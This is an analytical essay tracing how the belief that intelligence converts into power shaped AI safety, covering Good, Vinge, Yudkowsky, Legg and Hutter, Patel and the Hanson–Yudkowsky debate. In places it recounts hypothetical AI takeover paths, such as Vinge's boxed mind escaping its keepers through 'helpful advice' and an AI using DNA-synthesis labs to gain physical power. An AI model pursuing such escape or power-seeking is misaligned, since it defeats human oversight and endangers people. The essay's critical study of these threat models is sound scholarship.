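# How the belief that intelligence brings power shaped AI safety

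## Where the belief came from and what it claims

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many founders of the field, and some founders of the leading AI companies, shared the belief that a system with enough intelligence can use it to gain almost any other kind of power. On this view, a mind that reasons well and learns fast does not need to start with money, soldiers or factories, because it can work out how to get them.

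General intelligence is the ability to reason, learn and solve problems across many fields, rather than skill at one task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with this ability at roughly the human level. A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Brundage's (2015) review of *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes it as one that "vastly exceeds human levels of intelligence in virtually all areas". Alignment is the work of giving AI systems the goals people intend them to have. A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps and with what means.

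The belief matters most in threat models. Anyone who describes how a computer program could endanger humanity has to explain how a program on a server could cause events in the physical world, and the belief provides that explanation.

### Three strengths of one claim

In this report, the conversion claim is the belief that a system with enough general intelligence can turn that intelligence into power over the world. Some people have held much stronger versions of it than others.

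The weak form of the belief, which hardly anyone disputes, is that intelligence is one of several things that help in gaining power. A clever farmer gets more out of a field than a dull neighbour, but still needs the field, the seed and the rain.

The middle form of the belief is that a sufficiently intelligent system can obtain the inputs it lacks, such as money, machines and allies, faster than others can stop it. Similarly, an immigrant might arrive with one suitcase, find work, win a lender's trust and own the largest building firm in town fifteen years later. The claim depends heavily on others failing to stop the system, just as the immigrant's success depends on the established builders being too slow or inattentive to shut the newcomer out.

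The strong form of the belief is that intelligence alone, starting from little more than an internet connection, is enough to gain power within days or weeks. A fraudster who telephones a bookkeeper and has the company's savings by the afternoon does this on a small scale. In the strong form, a sufficiently intelligent stranger with a telephone could control the town's bank, police and power station by the end of the month. No human has done that, so anyone who holds the strong form needs evidence other than human careers.

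Showing that factories take years to build greatly weakens the strong form of the belief. The middle form may still be true, provided nobody interferes during those years.

### Good and Vinge

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War, set out the first piece in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He reasoned that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would then hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. Whether this led to utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled those problems. Good thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

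The better-known version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and human intelligence falls far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

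Good claimed surprisingly little about power in the passage. The loop he described is confined to the design of machines, and how far the returns on self-improvement hold up is a separate question. The machine doesn't acquire land or money. In the 1959 version, people hand the problems over to it, so any power it gains comes through delegation. That requires only the weak form: a machine that is very good at science, plus people who supply the laboratories and act on its results. The proviso about docility hints at more, since nobody worries much about controlling a merely helpful adviser. But Good did not explain what a machine that wasn't docile would do, or what means it would have to do it.

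Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, supplied some of the missing account in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he prepared for a symposium that a NASA research center co-sponsored. He quoted Good's passage and complained that Good had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". Such a machine, Vinge argued, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and all the older models of the future stop working. He expected the means to create such intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from AI, large computer networks that "wake up", very close interfaces between people and computers, or biological improvement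 of the human brain.

Vinge based his expectation of rapid change on a comparison with evolution. Animals can make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection, because every trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such mental trials at much higher speeds would open the same kind of gap between themselves and humans.

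Vinge's argument about confinement bears most directly on power. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had argued that people could keep superhuman machines behind physical barriers or rules and use their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being a prisoner at home, with only a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, one minute for the masters is nearly two years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner, given years of their own time, would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. He called this kind of mind, humanlike but much faster, "weak superhumanity". He ranked "strong superhumanity" above it, as a mind that also differs in quality. His reason was that a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would probably never reach a human insight, even after living through a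 thousand years.

The prisoner story applies the strong form on a small scale, since the prisoner has only a data link and gets out by thinking. It is persuasive about how much time the prisoner would have to think, but much less so about what the prisoner could learn or do in that time. The same ratio that gives the prisoner two years to compose a message also stretches a one-day experiment to more than 2,700 years of the prisoner's time, so new information would arrive very slowly. Even after escaping the house, the prisoner would still be some way from running the country. When Vinge considered what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, after the Singularity, he wrote, "I have only analogies to point to", and chose the rise of humankind.

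Another argument in the essay requires only the weak form of the belief. Vinge held that no government could stop the Singularity, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage and a ban only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also remarked that without superhuman minds the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He seems to have accepted that societies take up technology slowly, and to have expected superhuman intelligence to remove that limit, though he did not describe how.

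### The network

Vinge had readers on the extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for radical technology had discussed AI, nanotechnology and other subjects since 1991. Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, joined when the list launched, and Bostrom joined in 1995. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, took part from the mid-1990s; he had no formal education beyond his teens. Peter Thiel, who would co-found PayPal, also posted there. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people, including Yudkowsky, to comment on Vinge's essay.

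In July 2000 Yudkowsky formed the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. For years it did little more than support his own research. Bostrom was one of its advisers and in 2005 became founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Thiel gave the Singularity Institute $100,000 in February 2006, and that year it began holding an annual Singularity Summit. From November 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky's almost daily posts there became the initial content for LessWrong, a discussion site that opened in 2009. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, met Thiel through the 2010 summit, and he became an early investor in DeepMind.

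The overlaps also appear in print. Yudkowsky (2006), a draft chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited, thanks both Bostrom and Hanson for comments. It also explains its short list of references by saying that "there are no existing major works to cite", which is a little unfair to Good's work. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is a book from MIRI, and its author note lists Hanson at Bostrom's institute. In a circle this small, several members stating the same belief is weaker evidence than several independent judgments would be. The members did disagree on some points, though, and Hanson argued in the debate that an intelligence explosion would be slower and more gradual than Yudkowsky expected.

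### Yudkowsky's argument from the human species

Good and Vinge wrote mostly about runaway progress and discussed power only in passing. Yudkowsky made power his subject. His 2007 essay for MIRI, *The Power of Intelligence*, is the plainest statement among the founding texts of the claim that intelligence can be converted into power.

The essay describes early humans as an outside observer might have seen them. Five million years ago predators had teeth and claws, prey had shells and venoms, and no species had an ultimate weapon. Then a soft animal appeared with none of these. A sensible observer would have ruled out its later achievements, because soft fingers cannot cut stone, no animal's body gets hot enough to melt metal, and DNA is far too small to pick up. Yet its descendants made steel, edited DNA and left footprints on the Moon. Yudkowsky then asks why an AI should need a programmer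 to build it a robot body before it can do anything interesting over the internet.

He answers the usual objections by arguing that the thing an AI supposedly lacks is a product of minds. People say that professional success takes more than intelligence, he writes, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys", and that being clever will not stop a bullet, "as if guns had grown on trees". When they ask where an AI would get money, he replies that the first humans had none either and had to invent it.

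The chapter words the argument more carefully. Yudkowsky writes that the whole range from village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human, so the right comparison for a superintelligence is between species. Psychologists measure differences between people with the g-factor, a statistical abstraction from the correlation between scores on different intelligence tests. Yudkowsky calls these differences "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". Someone who has them in mind thinks of a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire executive with an IQ of 120, and concludes that intelligence does not count for much. This overlooks that both are far more intelligent than a chimpanzee.

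This defeats the objection that an AI is no threat because it has no hands, since what an AI lacks on its first day proves little about what it will have later. That supports the middle form, except for the clause about speed and opposition, for which the human precedent is weaker evidence.

Human intelligence was slow to bring power. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and for most of that time much the same brain produced stone tools. Steel and moon rockets came after people had built up knowledge over many generations and lived in numbers large enough to specialise. The brain was necessary but, for most of the period, far from sufficient. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this point. In his essay, he mocks an observer so used to evolutionary time that a single year seems too short for anything to happen. Old timescales are indeed bad guides when a new process arrives, but that does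 not establish how fast the new process will be. A better reply is that an AI would start with the knowledge people have already written down and a market already in place, so it could skip the slow part. This is a good reply, but it also makes the AI's power depend on things that humans built and can, to some extent, withhold.

The other gap in the comparison is that lions could not oppose humans in the ways people might oppose an AI. Lions could not read human plans, pass a law or cut off the electricity. The human precedent shows what happens when the losing side does not understand the contest, and critics of the middle form dispute that people would be in that position against an AI.

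There is also a cost to the remark about kidneys. The chapter lists enthusiasm, social skills, education, musical talent and rationality as things other than "book smarts" that help people succeed, and points out that every one of them is cognitive. True, but an education also takes teachers and years. And the wider the word "intelligence" grows, the less anyone can infer from a machine's brilliance at some part of it. A system that excels at mathematics has not thereby shown that it can charm a lender. (How to define intelligence so that the claim says something is a problem that later writers took up formally.)

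The essay and this part of the chapter argue for the middle form, though the line about the internet is closer to the strong one. Later in the chapter, Yudkowsky goes further and sketches an AI that gets from internet access to molecular machinery in about a week, using laboratories that make DNA to order.

The institute's short case for its own work, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), is more cautious. It traces the intelligence explosion back to Good and names Vinge among the later authors, but the superintelligence it worries about has "access to pervasive data networks and autonomous robotics". If the AI has robots from the outset, the argument needs a claim only slightly stronger than the weak form. More recent restatements tend to take a middle position. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a forum post, holds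 that an agent better than humans at planning, persuasion and coordination "gains the leverage to take control of crucial resources and institutions", but does not state how long this takes.

### Two neighbouring claims

Arguments about AI risk usually combine the claim that intelligence brings power with two other claims, and people who reject one of the three often think they have refuted all of them.

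The forecast that AI will become very intelligent is separate from the conversion claim, that intelligence brings power. Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine by the date Good gave, but this did not weaken the conversion claim, which concerns what such a machine could do, not when anyone will build one. A successful forecast does not support the conversion claim by itself either. A machine that proves hard theorems is evidence that AI is becoming very intelligent, but it is evidence for conversion only when the skill brings in money, equipment or cooperation that the machine did not have before.

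The other claim is that an AI's goals may be bad. In his chapter, Yudkowsky calls confusing goals with capability the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. His example is the argument that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument gives no reason to think the superintelligence would have that goal. People make the same mistake when they argue that nobody should build AI because it could wipe out humanity, or that somebody should because it could save millions of lives. The belief that intelligence converts into power supports hope as readily as fear. Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine, and Yudkowsky worried that people who underrate intelligence would overlook AI as a remedy for other threats to humanity.

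Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed to indifference as the motive. Humans need scarce resources to live, and an AI with almost any goal might have another use for those resources. This gives a reason for conflict but doesn't establish who would win. A badly aligned program that would divert the world's energy to another use, but had no way to get any, would be fairly harmless.

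## Intelligence defined as the ability to achieve goals

Yudkowsky's remark about the kidneys works only if charm, persuasion and business sense all count as intelligence. Under the definition that AI safety writers quote most often, they count whenever they help an agent achieve its goals. That definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which compared definitions from psychologists and other experts, picked out what they had in common, and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". Hutter supervised Legg's doctorate, and Legg later co-founded DeepMind.

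An agent, in this sense, is anything that acts on its surroundings and gets feedback from them, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the "effect" of abilities like reasoning, planning and learning. They do not specify which abilities an agent needs, and they allow that a machine might produce the same effect with abilities humans lack. Because only results count, their definition of intelligence is very close to a definition of power.

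### The formula

Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score. The agent is π, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives its next action, or a probability for each possible action. The environment is μ. After each action, it returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the agent is doing. The formula uses rewards instead of stated goals because a dog or a simple program can't understand a goal explained in words, but people can train a dog with treats. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and the formula covers only environments where this total cannot exceed 1.

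The sign Σ means a sum, here over every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally, and the factor 2^(−K(μ)) sets their weights. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

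Simple environments get more weight, which rewards agents that expect simple patterns. The reason for this weighting is Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what they have seen. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next, but people who set intelligence tests mark 58 as wrong.

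The formula gives low scores to specialized systems. IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores very low because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation, picks that action nine times out of ten and otherwise picks at random.

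They also separate intelligence from success on a single occasion. In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but this time the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots the player. A dim player who had missed the pattern might have said no and lived. The player who said yes was still more intelligent, because intelligence means choosing the actions most likely to succeed, given what the agent knows.

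Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a practical substitute that uses randomly sampled programs for a simple idealised computer as environments. Agents that the researchers expected to be more intelligent scored higher, though random programs do not resemble real settings such as a bank or a parliament. The score also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which K is measured, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, therefore treat the score as relative to the machine.

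*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a problem that matters more for power. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on the environments below that line. The human world very probably takes more than 100 bits to describe. If so, its weight in the score is less than a million trillion trillionth, and whether an agent took over the world or failed to would hardly change its score. A good general learner would probably do well in complicated environments too, but the formula does not guarantee it. The formula therefore connects intelligence and power more loosely than the informal definition suggests.

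### Dividing by resources

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does not depend on how an agent gets its results. An enormous table of answers, prepared in advance, would score as well as a clever algorithm that gave the same answers. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a blog post from October 2008, Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence as an agent's optimisation power divided by the resources it uses. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then both at the Singularity Institute, later adopted this definition in a paper on the intelligence explosion.

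Optimisation power is the ability to steer the future towards outcomes the agent prefers. Yudkowsky proposed measuring it by ranking all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and calculating what fraction are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. If only one in a thousand is that good, the agent has exerted about 10 bits of optimisation power, because halving a thousand possibilities ten times leaves about one.

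A large number of bits does not always mean a hard problem. Suppose a program has to print ten million ones and zeros so that no two neighbours are the same. Only two strings out of 2^10,000,000 qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, although a beginner could write the program in a minute. Far more strings would play as a pleasant song, so composing one counts for fewer bits despite being much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a person sees the short program at once. For a blind search, it would be the harder of the two.

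Because this definition divides achievement by the resources used, evolution does not count as highly intelligent. Natural selection produced both the bee and the beaver, but it took billions of years of the real-world trials that Vinge contrasted with human thought. A human engineer can look at both animals and build a dam with a honeycomb structure for strength.

Hanson thought that Yudkowsky's division by resources made little sense. He suggested using what economists call a production function, which relates a process's output to all its inputs and so shows how much the output rises when one input grows. Yudkowsky conceded that his division was mostly a reminder to pay attention to resources, but he doubted that economic data could settle much, because market prices reflect only the differences in intelligence among humans.

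Yudkowsky's version is useful for discussing power because it separates how well an agent uses its resources from how many it has. He accepted that when two equally intelligent sides compete, the richer one usually wins. A brilliant agent with almost nothing might therefore have very little effect on the world. According to the conversion claim, it could use that small effect to get more resources, and use those to get still more. The claim could be false under this definition, so it is worth arguing about.

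### Stalin and the physicists

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who often interviews AI researchers on his podcast, describes a conversation that exposed the problem with the broader definition. Someone asked him what intelligence is, and he gave roughly Legg and Hutter's answer. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the objection. He had in effect defined intelligence as power, and by that definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Yet people who talk about superintelligence do not mean a more powerful version of Trump.

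He could have retreated to a narrower definition, such as skill at handling abstract concepts. But the most powerful people do not have the most of that skill, and Patel suspects that extreme power correlates even less with it than with height. "The physicists are not running the world," he writes. (Angela Merkel, who trained as a physicist, governed Germany for sixteen years, but she is an exception.)

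Both definitions cause trouble for the claim that intelligence converts into power. If intelligence means achieving goals, it brings power more or less by definition, because power helps with most goals. But no exam measures intelligence in that sense, so a high score in coding or mathematics does not show that a machine has it. If intelligence means skill at reasoning, exams can measure it, but someone must still show that this skill leads to power. It is circular, or at least misleading, to use exam results to establish that a machine is intelligent and then switch to the broad definition to conclude that it will be powerful.

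Stalin is a weaker counterexample to Legg and Hutter's definition than to the slogan. They define intelligence by how well an agent would do across many environments, whereas Stalin's career is one result in one environment, and luck presumably played some part in it. They also saw the danger of judging by outcomes, remarking that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. People can also achieve their goals without gaining power over anyone, as when a physicist who wants to understand quarks comes to understand them.

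They were just as wary of intelligence tests, because a computer could use separate programs for number sequences, shape puzzles and verbal analogies to earn a respectable IQ score while being "next to useless" at anything else.

One way to avoid this circularity is to measure a machine's ability on some tasks and use it to predict success at different ones, since that prediction could fail. For example, a machine's results in programming might predict whether it can earn money or win a negotiation. But evidence that programming skill helps a machine earn money would not show that it also helps the machine win the loyalty of an army, so each kind of power needs its own evidence.

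Patel is sceptical that intelligence brings power to current AI systems. He accepts that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But companies make their models smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he sees no strong correlation between being good at those tasks and having power. He thinks games like Diplomacy and Go mislead people, because their designers isolated and rewarded strategic reasoning. In his view, real-world power comes more from the authority and trust that make large numbers of people cooperate.

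Patel also distinguishes individuals from groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and thinks this is a better model than a single AI that outthinks everyone.

Lucas Klein, commenting on Patel's essay, defended the role of individual intelligence by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Klein argued that intelligence can be a strong input even though charisma and a taste for risk also matter. Another commenter thought ten more IQ points would have made Trump less effective, because televised politics rewards instinct and a candidate who pauses to think looks weak. Both could be right, since a politician may need a certain amount of intelligence to compete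 at all but gain little from having more.

Other replies accept the point about groups but use it to argue against Patel's conclusion. Klein noted that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and share memories between the copies. A longer reply, under a repost of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people have different abilities, so power among humans goes to whoever can direct the others. An AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and then run as thousands of cooperating copies. This is a good answer to the line about physicists, many of whom lack power because their talent is for physics and few of them seek power. But it assumes that the copies would share the same goals and that people would give them the opportunity to act.

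The contrast between outcompeting and outthinking may also be smaller than it looks. One reader pointed to Amazon, which beats its rivals largely by thinking very hard about its supply chain. If automated firms outcompeted everyone else, AI systems could still end up running much of the economy. That would take longer than a few weeks, so Patel's picture conflicts with the strong form of the belief. It is much closer to the middle form, though in his version the firms win customers and nobody necessarily tries to stop them.

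### What test scores predict

Patel's contrast between individuals and nations comes from the economist Garett Jones, and there are data on both sides of it.

Among individuals, the link between intelligence and income is modest. In 2007 the sociologist Tarmo Strenze pooled studies that tested people when they were young and recorded their income later. The correlation was about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so only about 4 percent of the variation in income (the correlation squared) goes with variation in test scores. Jay Zagorsky studied a large sample of Americans in their forties and found that people with higher IQ scores earned more but, with other factors held constant, were not detectably wealthier. In Sweden, Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues compared the pay of about 59,000 men with their scores on a military entrance test. Average ability rose with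 pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off, and the best-paid 1 percent scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay.

Test scores have a steeper relation to income across countries than among individuals. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared 50 countries and found that one standard deviation in school test scores went with about two percentage points more economic growth per year between 1960 and 2000. Jones and the psychologist Joel Schneider started from the finding that one IQ point predicts about 1 percent higher wages for an individual. If this private benefit were the whole effect, differences in national scores would account for only about a sixth of the income inequality between countries. The observed national relation is several times steeper. Jones attributes much of the remainder to spillovers, in which people benefit from intelligent neighbours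 who save more, cooperate more and can run complicated industries together.

The individual figures look small partly because of range restriction. When everyone in a sample has roughly the same amount of a trait, the trait cannot explain much of the difference between them. Height matters a lot in basketball, but the tallest professional is often not the best player, because nearly all professionals are tall. Income studies compare humans with other humans, so a low correlation is weak evidence about an agent far outside the human range. Nor does range restriction show that the benefits of intelligence continue beyond that range. The Swedish plateau is some reason to doubt that they do, though luck plays a large part in very high pay, and an army test for sorting recruits may not distinguish well among the most able.

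National correlations, on the other hand, look large partly because averaging over millions of people cancels out individual luck. That would strengthen the correlation even if nobody gained anything from clever neighbours. But averaging alone would not make the relation steeper, so the steepness that Jones emphasises is better evidence for spillovers than the strong correlation that Patel mentions.

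Both sets of figures are confounded, meaning that a third factor influences both test scores and income. Wealthy parents can give their children better schooling, which raises test scores, and useful contacts, which help them earn more. Honest government might improve both a country's schools and its businesses. Higher income also partly causes higher scores, since rich countries can pay for the food, medicine and teaching that raise them. Some of the national IQ figures, especially for poor countries, come from small or unrepresentative samples.

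If Jones is right about spillovers, thousands of cooperating AI copies would be more like a nation of clever people than like one clever person. Patel's own evidence would then support the middle form. But the estimates come from societies that already had courts, schools and property, and a group of copies would have to borrow or replace these institutions.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Because human data cover such a narrow range, defenders of the conversion claim often compare species instead. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

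1. Humans largely decide what happens to chimpanzees, and chimpanzees do not decide what happens to humans.
2. Humans did not gain this position through better bodies.
3. They gained it through greater intelligence.
4. An AI could exceed humans in intelligence by as much as humans exceed chimpanzees.
5. Therefore an AI could gain a similar position over humans.

Nobody seriously disputes the first premise. The second is slightly too strong, because humans throw much better than other apes and can run for hours without overheating because they sweat. These abilities help with hunting, but they do not explain why humans can keep other apes in zoos.

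Most of the dispute concerns the third premise. David Chapman, a writer who trained as an AI researcher, credits the late rise of human power to cultural evolution, in which people copy what others have worked out, change it a little and pass it on. He adds that the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from a rise in innate intelligence. He goes too far when he puts early humans level with chimpanzees, since early humans controlled fire, hunted mammoths and settled several continents long before they farmed.

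The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected evidence for a similar view. In one experiment he discusses, children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning from others. He also retells the story of Burke and Wills, two explorers who died in 1861 in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern eaten locally, but did not know how to prepare it safely. Presumably nothing was wrong with their brains, but they lacked knowledge that other people had built up through many generations of trial and error.

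This suggests another explanation of the gap between the species. Perhaps humans became just intelligent enough for complex language, which then let them pool knowledge across billions of people. In that case, the gap came from crossing a threshold, and an AI could not gain the same advantage over humans, because they have already crossed it.

Defenders reply that culture requires intelligence. Chimpanzees that grow up in human homes hear speech and see tools every day, but do not learn to hold a conversation or build a radio. This is convincing evidence that human power requires human intelligence, but it does not show that more intelligence would bring another gain of the same size, which is what the argument depends on.

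They can also repeat Yudkowsky's point that charm and cunning are products of the brain. One reader of his essay asked whether everything that happens in the brain then counts as intelligence. If so, the third premise is easier to accept, since language and social learning count too. But the fourth premise is harder to accept, because an AI would have to surpass humans at charm and cunning as well as mathematics.

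The fourth premise also needs a scale on which the two gaps could be equal. IQ doesn't provide one because it only compares a person with a larger group, as Legg and Hutter point out. Their own score applies to any agent, but it has a maximum. If humans score above a thousandth of that maximum, nothing can be a thousand times as intelligent as a human by this measure. Because complicated environments have so little weight in the score, an enormous improvement in them could raise it only slightly. Without a usable scale, "as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees" is an analogy, and evidence for it has to come from what particular systems can do.

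The best reply to Chapman and Henrich accepts their account of where human power came from. An AI system could start with what people have already written down and pass new lessons directly to its copies, whereas a human teacher needs years for each new class. If pooled knowledge made humans powerful, a system that pools knowledge faster would have the same kind of advantage. It would still lack whatever nobody had written down or tried yet, just as Burke and Wills lacked knowledge about nardoo, and would have to ask someone or experiment. That would be a serious difficulty for a lone mind with only a few weeks, but a much smaller one for many copies that can work alongside people for years.

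## The intelligence explosion and what could limit it

AI might gain power faster through an intelligence explosion, the loop Good described in which AI improves AI, than by having thousands of copies work alongside people for years.

The loop matters to the conversion claim because of how much intelligence it might supply. A company with a slightly better adviser still has to wait for permits, parts and test results. Defenders of the strong form reply that a vastly better mind would find ways around these delays. It might need fewer experiments, or talk someone into lending it the equipment. But this reply assumes that such a mind could emerge before anyone can react, and the intelligence explosion is the usual explanation of how that could happen.

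If the loop is weak, the strong form loses most of its support. The middle form loses less, because a system could collect money and allies over several years without improving itself. But its rivals would have the same amount of time, and they might have AI systems nearly as good.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this as an open quantitative question. If an AI uses some of its thinking to give itself faster hardware or better algorithms, it can then do more thinking. Yudkowsky asked how much more, and called the answer the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

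He explained the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in steps. After each step the neutron level rose and then settled, until the last pull brought k to 1.0006. The level then kept climbing, doubling every two minutes, and Fermi's team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

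The doubling took as long as two minutes only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, k was 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had alone given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. An increase of less than one percent in k would therefore have made the reaction too fast for people to manage. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to know where that threshold was. Nobody understands minds that well, and Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate the equivalent number for AI. He hoped only to find out whether it was below 1, slightly above 1 or far above it.

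The case for a k below 1, which he called an "intelligence fizzle", is that many computing problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain, and that researchers find the easy improvements first. Suppose a million units of work produce an improvement equal to the logarithm of a million, which is 6 in base 10. If the AI adds those 6 units to the original million, the next improvement is about 6.000003, and further rounds add almost nothing. In this world people could build a machine as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million copies would achieve only a little more than one, and hiring humans would be cheaper.

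A k slightly above 1 would produce growth like that of the existing economy. For decades, clever people have made discoveries and reinvested the proceeds, and the world economy has grown roughly exponentially. On this view, having AIs do some of that work changes nothing fundamental, and any single AI is tiny beside an economy of seven billion people. Growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the thinking, and no single AI is responsible for the increase. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this position to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy's doubling time might fall to between a month and a year.

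Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence for a k far above 1. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence apparently did not need exponentially more natural selection. He added that humans invented farming, science and computers but could never use the proceeds to speed up their own neurons. An AI could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal more computing power, without first building a chip factory. These quick reinvestments correspond to the prompt neutrons.

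None of these arguments is very strong. The history of science would be hard to explain if a million researchers achieved only slightly more than one. Yudkowsky himself called his summary of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it is based on how much natural selection achieved in a given time, which may differ a lot from what an engineer achieves with a year of thought. The point about neurons seems better to me than either because it identifies something an AI could do and humans could not, though it doesn't show how much the AI would gain.

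Yudkowsky also noted that an AI differs from a reactor because a pile of uranium does not push the control rod back out, whereas an agent that runs short of something will look for a way around the shortage. He therefore thought the problem belonged more to economics than to physics. An AI that runs short of chips halfway through an intelligence explosion has to obtain more, so it may need some power over the world before the explosion can finish. This is a problem for anyone who expects the power to come only afterwards.

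### One project or a whole economy

Even if the returns on improving AI are good, it matters who gets them. If a single project pulls far ahead, everyone else may be too slow to stop it, but if thousands of firms improve together, an ambitious AI will face opponents who have AI of their own. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over this in 2008.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It picks a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge with costs low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Tools that improve tools are common, he noted, but the bursts of progress they cause usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

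Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a clear plan for self-improvement and was years ahead of almost everyone. But in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped the team much, because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

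Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far a winner pulls ahead. The lead grows when early wins make later ones easier or when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and it shrinks when firms need each other's products or when information leaks. Winners gained a smaller lead from farming and industry than from the origin of life, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

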